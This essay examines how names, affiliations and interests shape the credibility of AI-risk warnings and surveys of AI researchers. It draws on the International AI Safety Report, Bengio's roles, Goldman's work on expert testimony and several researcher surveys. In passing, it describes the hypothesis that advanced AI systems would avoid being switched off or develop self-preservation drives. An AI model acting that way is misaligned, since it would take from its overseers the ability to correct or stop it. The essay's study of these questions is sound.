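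The paper has no competing-interests statement either. Its author list shows that Pachocki works at OpenAI and Clark at Anthropic, but gives only the University of California, Berkeley, for Dawn Song. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. *Science* requires authors to complete a form that asks them to disclose such roles.

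The authors probably lost little publicity by not publishing in a journal. News outlets in several countries covered the paper on or soon after the day of its release, and a journal's name would have added little to those of Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. Less famous authors would have lost more, because reporters and officials would have had fewer other reasons to take them seriously.

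### How the International AI Safety Report is made

An assessment report has to be acceptable to governments as a fair summary even when they disagree about policy. Governments nominate an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report but don't control the text. Bengio chairs the report, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes it. Experts write the chapters and revise them after comments from the panel and other reviewers, including people at companies and civil society groups.

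Some of the governments' nominees are not officials. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, while Kenya chose someone from its technology ministry. The nominees' comments can change a draft, but the writers decide what to accept. The UN's climate panel gives governments much more power, because their delegates must approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but the process is slow and lets governments bargain over the wording.

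A government that dislikes the AI report can still withdraw its support. The US had a representative on the panel for the first full edition but not for the second, in February 2026. This arrangement keeps the writers independent, but they can't guarantee that the countries with the largest AI companies will support the report.

The writers record most disagreement in the main text by describing where experts differ and why. The interim version of May 2024 also had a separate section for differing views. In it, Ireland's representative objected that the language could make the future look bleak whatever people did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. Adding a citation can't easily settle this objection, because it concerns tone rather than a particular fact.

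The contributors include prominent sceptics of claims about extreme risk. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* names Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that people often exaggerate what AI can do. Their participation makes it harder for the writers to present a disputed view as settled, though it doesn't mean they agree with every sentence.

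Because the report doesn't recommend policies, governments that disagree about regulation can use the same account of the evidence, and the experts avoid the value judgements that a recommendation requires. The first full edition explained, for example, that acting early on weak evidence could lead to unnecessary rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected, but it left ministers to decide between them. The report's choice of topics can still favour one side, because a report about risks will give readers more reasons to worry than one about benefits.

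Since a yearly report goes out of date quickly, the team also published two shorter updates, one on AI capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. The writers of the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced strong test results for its o3 model. Bengio discussed those results in a separate chair's note, so readers could tell that this part came from him rather than from all 96 experts.

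### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 has the narrower aim of agreeing on what researchers should study. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, including participants from both the US and China, met in Singapore that April. They grouped the research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. Their recommendations are mostly for researchers and their funders, so governments could support the work without accepting new regulation. Rival companies also have reason to share this kind of research, because an accident at one of them could harm them all.

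The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they are to produce a summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it should help governments decide without telling them what to do. The panel covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, a broader remit than that of the International AI Safety Report. The UN's membership also gives the panel a stronger claim to represent poorer countries, though the US voted against appointing its members.

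### Bengio as assessor and advocate

Bengio has written or signed many of the calls for action since 2023 while also leading the main assessment of the evidence. On the September 2026 paper, he lists his affiliations as the Université de Montréal, the research institute Mila, and LawZero. He founded Mila and LawZero, according to BetaKit. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 with $30 million to build AI systems that don't act as agents, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

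He doesn't list his UN role or his work as chair of the International AI Safety Report. TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* describes him as the head of the UN's AI experts, which is at best a simplification, since the General Assembly's resolution gives the UN panel two co-chairs.

Bengio's assessment work and his policy recommendations have sometimes come out within days of each other. In May 2024 the interim assessment appeared three days before his *Science* article with Hinton and others. Mindermann was the assessment's scientific lead and the article's last author. In October 2025 Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence a week after the assessment's first update. He said that new AI systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

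The main objection is that a chair can influence a report without inserting any recommendations. He can affect who writes it, which risks get the most space, and which disagreements it mentions. A chair who has publicly called for a ban may also find it harder to notice weak evidence on his own side. Even if he is fair, his position gives sceptical officials an easy reason to dismiss the report. LawZero is another possible conflict of interest, because rules against AI agents could make its approach more attractive to funders.

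Bengio formally separates his opinions from the report in the disclaimer to the first full edition. The disclaimer states that the report doesn't represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments involved. But it also gives Bengio, as chair, ultimate responsibility for the report and credits him with overseeing it from beginning to end.

There is some evidence that the separation works. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could make humanity extinct within a decade, while the assessment describes the evidence on loss of control as limited and reports that experts disagree widely about it. If he had used the report to repeat his own views, it would probably have been more alarming. But this can't show what the experts would have written under another chair.

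Banning advocates from chairing would remove this doubt, but it would also exclude many of the best-known experts, and a chair who had never taken a public position could still have strong private views. Appointing a co-chair with a different view of the risks would be less drastic. The organisers could also publish the comments on each draft and the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, so that outsiders could see which objections the writers rejected.

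## How the names on a document affect its credibility

When *Science* published the article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in May 2024, the University of Oxford's press release listed "notable co-authors", including the world's most-cited computer scientist (Hinton), the most-cited scholar in AI security and privacy (Dawn Song), China's first Turing Award winner (Andrew Yao), and writers of standard textbooks on AI and on machine learning theory. It described the historian Yuval Noah Harari as one of the world's most influential public intellectuals. The release also mentioned "Nobel laureates", although Daniel Kahneman was the only one among the co-authors at the time, and Hinton did not win his prize until five months later.

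Someone who recommended the article *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in a forum post told readers that its "very respectable cast of authors" shouldn't affect whether they think its claims are true. The writer mentioned the authors only because policymakers would take them into account.

That advice suits readers who can check the claims themselves. An official with no training in machine learning can't, so she has to rely partly on who is making them. She needs to know whom to trust, on which questions, and how much a long list of names should add to a document's credibility.

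### Signs a layperson can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman calls much of an expert's argument esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth speaker may simply be a practised debater. Open letters give readers even less evidence, since the signatories don't have to answer an opponent.

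Prizes, degrees and academic posts show that experts in a field think someone has mastered it. A Turing Award is therefore good evidence of expertise in computing but little evidence of expertise in administrative law.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A prediction can be hard for a novice to assess when an expert makes it but easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Some predictions about AI can be checked in the same way. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems have reached a winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. An official can find out who expected this without understanding the proofs.

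Track records help much less with the most important claims. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and someone who predicted the Olympiad result may not know whether a licensing agency would work. The official also needs some expertise of her own to judge which past predictions are relevant.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in policy

A proposal to license exceptionally capable AI systems depends on several kinds of knowledge. Machine learning researchers can explain why a system might behave differently after a test. Forecasters may be better at estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Lawyers know what powers an agency has, and people who have regulated aircraft or medicines know how companies respond to inspectors. A Turing Award winner has no special authority on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

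"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in May 2024, has authors with some of the relevant expertise. Oxford's list describes Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao and Gillian Hadfield as leading legal scholars and social scientists, and Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how people misjudge probabilities. But nobody on the list is described as having a record of accurate forecasts or experience running a regulator. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the article on the weaknesses of safety tests than on when those tests will matter most.

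Even within AI, expertise can be narrow. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The safety researchers knew these terms better but were less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts.

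Knowing a term isn't the same as understanding a risk, and someone could have considered and rejected instrumental convergence under another name. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited responded, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Still, the results are a good reason to ask what a signatory works on, because "AI expert" can describe someone who has studied loss of control for years or someone who has never read about it.

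Experts may also weigh risks differently from the people their advice would affect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that academic AI experts gave risks less weight relative to benefits than the public did. Experts can use their knowledge to correct a mistaken estimate of a risk, but not to show that their weighting is the right one.

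### How much another name adds

A claim does not always become more credible when more experts support it. Goldman showed this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but learning that they agree with him gives a listener no new evidence.

The argument is based on Bayes' rule, under which a piece of evidence should change a belief according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and expert X would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. X's endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the official's estimate to 80 percent.

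The effect of a second endorsement, from Y, depends on how Y reached it:

| How Y decides | Official's estimate after both endorse |
|---|---|
| Judges the evidence independently and is as reliable as X | 94% |
| Endorses 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones that X endorses | 86% |
| Endorses 70% of what X endorses, whether or not it is true | 80% |
| Endorses everything X endorses | 80% |

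In the third row, Y's disagreements with X have nothing to do with the truth, although he disagrees often enough to look like an independent thinker. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, Y has to be more likely to reject X's mistakes than X's correct conclusions. He could achieve this by running his own experiment or by looking hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

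Most experts are neither clones nor completely independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated what such people are worth together. Suppose *n* equally reliable experts each estimate the same number, such as the probability of a disaster. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

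σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If *m* experts were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, because averaging cancels the mistakes experts make separately and leaves the ones they share. The table applies the formula to 24 people, the number of authors on the first version of the *Science* article, and to 400, roughly the number of scientists who first signed the October 2026 letter.

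| Correlation *r* | 24 authors are worth | 400 signatories are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 400 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.27 | 9.78 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 1.995 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 376 people to the original 24 is worth less than a tenth of one independent expert. Adding one equally reliable person whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise the total from 1.92 to 2.92 independent experts, provided the official weighted her opinion properly. Someone recruiting authors to inform readers rather than impress them should therefore look for a competent outsider.

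The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between AI experts' errors about policy, and it probably varies by question. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair of experts, whereas real authors belong to groups of colleagues.

A signature on a document is more like a vote than an estimate to be averaged. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, points out that group size affects the two differently. More independent inputs make an average more precise, while in a majority vote they make a small bias among the voters more likely to decide the result. In both cases, though, a larger group adds little if its members copy one another. If 25 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If 24 of them copy the other one, the majority is right 60 percent of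 the time.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which each expert forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of the available pieces of evidence, with some random error. Experts' opinions correlate more when the pieces of evidence point the same way, when there are more of them, and when experts give them similar weights. Broomell and Budescu found that relationships within the evidence were central to this correlation.

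Experts' judgements can be highly correlated even when the experts disagree about what matters. Suppose two experts judge an AI system from a hacking test and a planning test. One gives the hacking test twice as much weight as the planning test, and the other does the reverse. In the model, their judgements correlate at 0.8 even if the two test results are unrelated. If the test results correlate at 0.5, their judgements correlate at 0.93.

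Correlations between experts' judgements are also high in other fields. Broomell and Budescu cite 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. These numbers can't be used directly in the table above because they measure how closely the judgements agree. Experts also agree when they are all right, so the correlation between their errors may be lower.

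AI experts can make the same errors because they read the same published test results, only a few companies have the most capable systems, and many of the experts trained or worked together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has 25 authors, 16 of whom listed a post at one of four universities: five at Berkeley, four each at Toronto and Oxford, and three at Tsinghua. The three at Tsinghua, in Beijing, may be less likely to share the others' errors than three more from Berkeley would have been, because they work with different colleagues and under a different government.

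The signing process also makes signatures less independent of one another. Some people sign because they admire someone already on the list, much as followers defer to a guru. Organisers also invite people they expect to agree. In a field of 20,000 qualified people, they could find 400 signatories for a text that only 2 percent supported. The length of a list therefore gives a minimum for how many people were willing to sign, but not the share of the field that agrees.

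### Names that recur

A reader who follows AI policy may feel that the experts keep confirming one another, when some of them are the same people. Bengio and Hinton both put their names to all five of these documents:

- the Statement on AI Risk (May 2023)
- *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (May 2024)
- the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025)
- *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026)
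- the scientists' letter on AI and cybersecurity (October 2026)

Song wrote at least two of the five with them. Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2024 article and signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

The author lists overlap much less further down. The three *Science* articles from April 2024, May 2024 and July 2025 have 50 author credits in total, shared among 46 people. The articles therefore draw on a fairly wide group, but headlines about the later appeals have focused on the two men who appear most often.

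It isn't suspicious for people who are worried about something to say so repeatedly. Bengio's fifth signature shows that he hasn't changed his mind since 2023, after seeing a lot of new evidence. But it adds much less credibility than a first signature from an equally knowledgeable former sceptic, who had a reason to resist the conclusion and so is less likely to have adopted Bengio's view uncritically.

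### The case for trusting company insiders

Employees of AI companies use models months before release, see tests that their companies never publish, and know which safety problems their colleagues have failed to solve. A professor who relies on published work lacks evidence like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so an insider's warning may be the only way the public learns of such evidence.

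Insiders may also harm their own interests by speaking. Many own shares that could lose value if governments slow AI development, and an employee who criticises her company may damage her career there. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* kept their names off the public list, which suggests that some expected signing publicly to hurt them, though others may simply value their privacy.

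The risk of losing their jobs discourages employees from signing a warning without good reason. Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. If an employee would have a 30 percent chance of signing when the danger is real and a 3 percent chance when it is not, her signature should raise the official's estimate to about 71 percent. Academics who sign the same text usually risk much less, so their signatures are weaker evidence in this respect.

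Insiders who ask for regulation are asking for rules that would bind their own employers. A company could avoid this trouble by saying its products were safe, as companies in most industries do. If people at several competing companies independently give the same warning, the simplest explanation may be that they have seen similar things.

### The case for distrusting them

A warning can also be good for business. Saying that a product might become powerful enough to threaten humanity implies that it will be extremely powerful, and investors may notice that part most. Employees who own shares gain if the price rises, even if nobody at the company asked them to speak. The warning also shifts attention from harms the company is causing now to dangers for which it may never be held responsible.

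Rules can protect large companies from smaller ones. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of a company's revenue when that revenue is $10 billion, and half when it is $20 million. Large companies can also lend the government experts to write the rules, and those experts may sincerely believe that their employer's way of working is the only safe one.

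Interests can bias even honest people. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could be because companies chose more promising drugs to study. Even so, knowing who funded a study gave readers a good clue to its conclusion.

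A signature on a warning is weaker evidence of danger if the signer profits from signing than if she stands to lose by it. An employee who gains either way might have a 60 percent chance of signing if the danger were real and a 50 percent chance if it weren't. An official who had put the chance of danger at 20 percent should then raise that estimate only to about 23 percent after seeing her signature. Outsiders usually can't check the private evidence she says she has, so it doesn't justify raising the estimate further.

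### Telling the two apart

The policies a document recommends often help readers judge whether the people named on it want to burden their rivals. Someone with that motive would favour rules that impose high fixed costs on every developer. They would have less reason to support rules that apply only to the largest models, or that make developers liable for harms their models cause. Bengio and colleagues asked for both, which doesn't fit that motive well, although rules for the largest models could still stop a smaller company from catching up.

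*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to interpret. Tools for slowing automated AI research would probably affect the leading companies first, because they do the most of it, but a slowdown that applied to everyone could also preserve their lead. Their support for the request could therefore reflect either concern about risk or self-interest, and an official would learn more from seeing whether they supported a specific law that threatened their revenue.

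Suspicion about motives should apply to both sides. Employees who call their products safe have at least as obvious an interest as those who call them dangerous, and so do investors who oppose regulation. But a motive doesn't make a claim false, since a large company could profit from a safety rule that the public needs.

### What disclosures show

Oxford's press release describes all 25 authors of the 2024 article as academic experts. In the acknowledgments, seven of them disclose current or former roles at companies:

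| Author | Company role disclosed |
|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-founder of covariant.ai; investment partner at AIX Ventures |
| Jeff Clune | Senior research adviser to Google DeepMind |
| Trevor Darrell | Co-founder of Prompt AI |
| Anca Dragan | Joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was written |
| Gillian Hadfield | Senior policy adviser to OpenAI, 2018–2023 |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Chief technology officer of Mobileye |
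| Dawn Song | President of Oasis Labs |

These interests differ. Strict rules for frontier AI might help Google DeepMind against smaller rivals or cost it more than anyone else, and they might not affect a driver-assistance company at all. Even if the capture argument applies to the seven, it can't easily explain why the other 18 authors agreed.

Some authors had interests that would not appear in a list of companies. David Krueger had been a research director for the British government's AI task force and had joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit. Ashwin Acharya advised the Civic AI Security Program. People in such organisations usually believe in their cause, but their work also becomes more important when governments take AI risk seriously. A sceptic could reasonably count this as an interest, just as a supporter of regulation would count a seat on an AI company's board.

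A document's credibility depends partly on which of a person's posts it lists, as Song's case illustrates. In the 2024 article, she is a Berkeley professor who discloses her role at Oasis Labs. She signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 as a Meta employee, but the September paper on automated AI research listed only her Berkeley post.

Both affiliations are real, but readers could draw different conclusions from them. Someone reading the July statement could take her for an insider with private knowledge and something to lose, while someone reading the September paper could take her for an independent academic. A reader of both might count her twice, once as support from industry and once as support from universities. Listing every current post would prevent this and take one extra line.

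### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Scientists often worry that calling for a policy will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a specific policy.

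Readers found the climate scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, so the drop seems to have come from the particular policy rather than from advocacy itself. None of the versions significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group. An AI scientist might likewise lose a lot of credibility with some readers by calling for a ban on superintelligence, even if calling for safety tests did no harm, but the experiment can't show which AI policies would have this effect.

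Endorsing a politician seems riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told a random half of his 4,260 participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Among Donald Trump's supporters, the news greatly reduced trust in *Nature*, lowered trust in scientists generally, and cut requests for the journal's articles on vaccines by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

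AI appeals differ from *Nature*'s endorsement because they usually ask for a policy and attract signatories from both parties. If partisanship caused most of the damage to the journal's credibility, a list that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice may avoid it. But readers could instead react badly to whichever of the two they dislike. Zhang's experiment didn't include a mixed list, so it can't show how readers would respond to one.

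AI scientists may start with less trust than climate scientists. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. A major reason was concern that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less divided by party, however. The surveys weren't experiments, so they can't show whether a public warning would make AI scientists look more responsible or make their work look more dangerous.

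### Experiments with AI warnings

Part of Field's survey comes closest to testing different messengers. He randomly assigned the experts to read one of four texts: an excerpt by Russell about alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI risk on a five-point scale before and after reading.

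The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes weren't statistically significant. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Because each author's text was different, that could be due to his reputation, his arguments or his calmer tone. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed small or moderate differences between the authors.

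Kestin and Soares studied a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

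Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but respondents chose from wide ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift it a long way. About 61 percent of respondents stayed in the same range.

Prior knowledge made a clear difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are far too few to show that experts find such arguments unconvincing, and nobody checked whether the ten really were experts.

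The study can't show how much Soares's name or position mattered, because everyone heard the same speaker. It had no control group that heard a different talk, so the rise could partly reflect people giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At most, the results show that an hour of argument and discussion persuaded some interested people, at least for the length of the event.

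No published study appears to isolate the effect of authorship on belief in AI recommendations. To do that, researchers would need to give everyone the same text and randomly vary only the names, with none for some readers and famous academics, company employees or little-known regulators for others. About 400 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a small difference. The researchers should ask separately whether readers believe the factual claims and whether they support the policy, because a famous name might affect only one of these. Organisers of an open letter could run such a test before release, while they are deciding whose names to put first.

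## How other researchers have responded

A long list of signatories on a statement doesn't show what share of the field agrees with it, and people who reject the warnings have gathered signatures too. In July 2023, more than 1,370 people signed a letter from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, which said AI was "not an existential threat to humanity", as Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*.

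Surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than signed statements because they also reach people who never sign anything. They suggest that most AI researchers agree with the signatories' calls for more safety research, but the larger surveys found only about a third in favour of slower progress.

### What surveys have found

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, 15 percent of those it contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5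 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On the general version of the question, the median answer had risen from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

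The doubling exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. Across all three versions, about 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance in 2023, and 51 percent did in 2024.

Asking researchers about their priorities gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent).

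The 3 percent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They used about 50 categories, and none got more than 11 percent. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, since some answers may have counted in more than one category. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary of the survey, likewise says that the 3 percent figure is incomplete.

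The two results are compatible because a researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 43 and 46 percent said the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals.

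Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys wanted society to give safety research a higher priority (70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024), but they were much more divided about speed. Asked in 2023 which pace of global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. In 2024 it was 34 percent each, although support for "much slower" progress had grown from 5 to 9 percent. Only about a third wanted a slowdown in 2023 even though respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the common objection that competitors would get ahead.

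The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a related question for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77 percent of the 475 respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But 70 percent opposed a halt on research aimed at AGI that would last until people could fully control such systems. The proposed halt resembles the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, though AGI would be less capable than superintelligence.

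Opinion may have shifted since the summer of 2026, but the evidence is thin. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October, and almost 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A month later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. That could be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop also counted. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about nine points, so 40 percent isn't clearly different from the 34 percent of 2024.

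| Survey | When | Response rate | Answers analysed | Main result for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third | October 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 70% want more priority for safety research |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 7.6% | 4,260 | 3% name existential risk as their main worry |
| AI Impacts, fourth | December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 34% prefer slower progress, 34% faster |
| AAAI panel | Published 2025 | – | 475 | 70% oppose halting AGI research until systems are controllable |
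| Field | Published 2025 | 10% | 111 | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | – | 103 | Almost 40% want frontier development slowed |

### Who answers, and what the wording does

Most people who receive these surveys do not answer them, so the results would overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to reply. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 26 percent of those who received the survey.

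AI Impacts tried to limit response bias in its 2023 survey by paying respondents and sending an invitation that revealed little about the questions. Most groups it compared responded at similar rates, and only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so activists probably didn't dominate the sample. But these checks can't rule out that people who replied held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

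The 7.6 percent response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey counts everyone who started it. About 5.3 percent of the 99,516 people they invited finished the survey, and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis.

Company researchers are probably underrepresented too. AI Impacts draws its sample from venues where the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, and 77 percent of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The surveys therefore show much more about the colleagues of Bengio and Russell than about those of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories.

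Wording can also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He said in the *Scientific American* article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

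AI Impacts explains in its methods *FAQ* that it had people talk through the questions aloud before the survey began, and that it asks about several topics in more than one way to see whether the wording matters. The wording often does matter. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close.

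The risk questions have a smaller inconsistency. In 2023 some people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and others estimated the chance that it would do so because humans couldn't control it. The second outcome can't be more likely, because the first includes it. Yet 51 percent of the people asked about the second gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the first. The gap could be random variation, but it is a good reason not to treat 5 percent and 10 percent as precise measurements.

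### Why experts disagree

Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement and found that researchers fell into two clusters. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. Its members tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

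Respondents who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15 percent thought that people could always turn an AI system off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The familiar group also had only about 25 people, and the survey's ten or so safety researchers were probably a large part of it. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" correlated weakly (−0.23) with thinking that others overstate the risks, so differences in that kind of knowledge would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

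Field's survey also shows why short statements attract so many signatures. While 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone who holds both views could sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and still object to most of the policies other signatories want.

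### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The March 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded within days. They argued that the letter drew attention to an imagined future and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. That June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of extinction suited technology companies and made it harder to regulate present harms.

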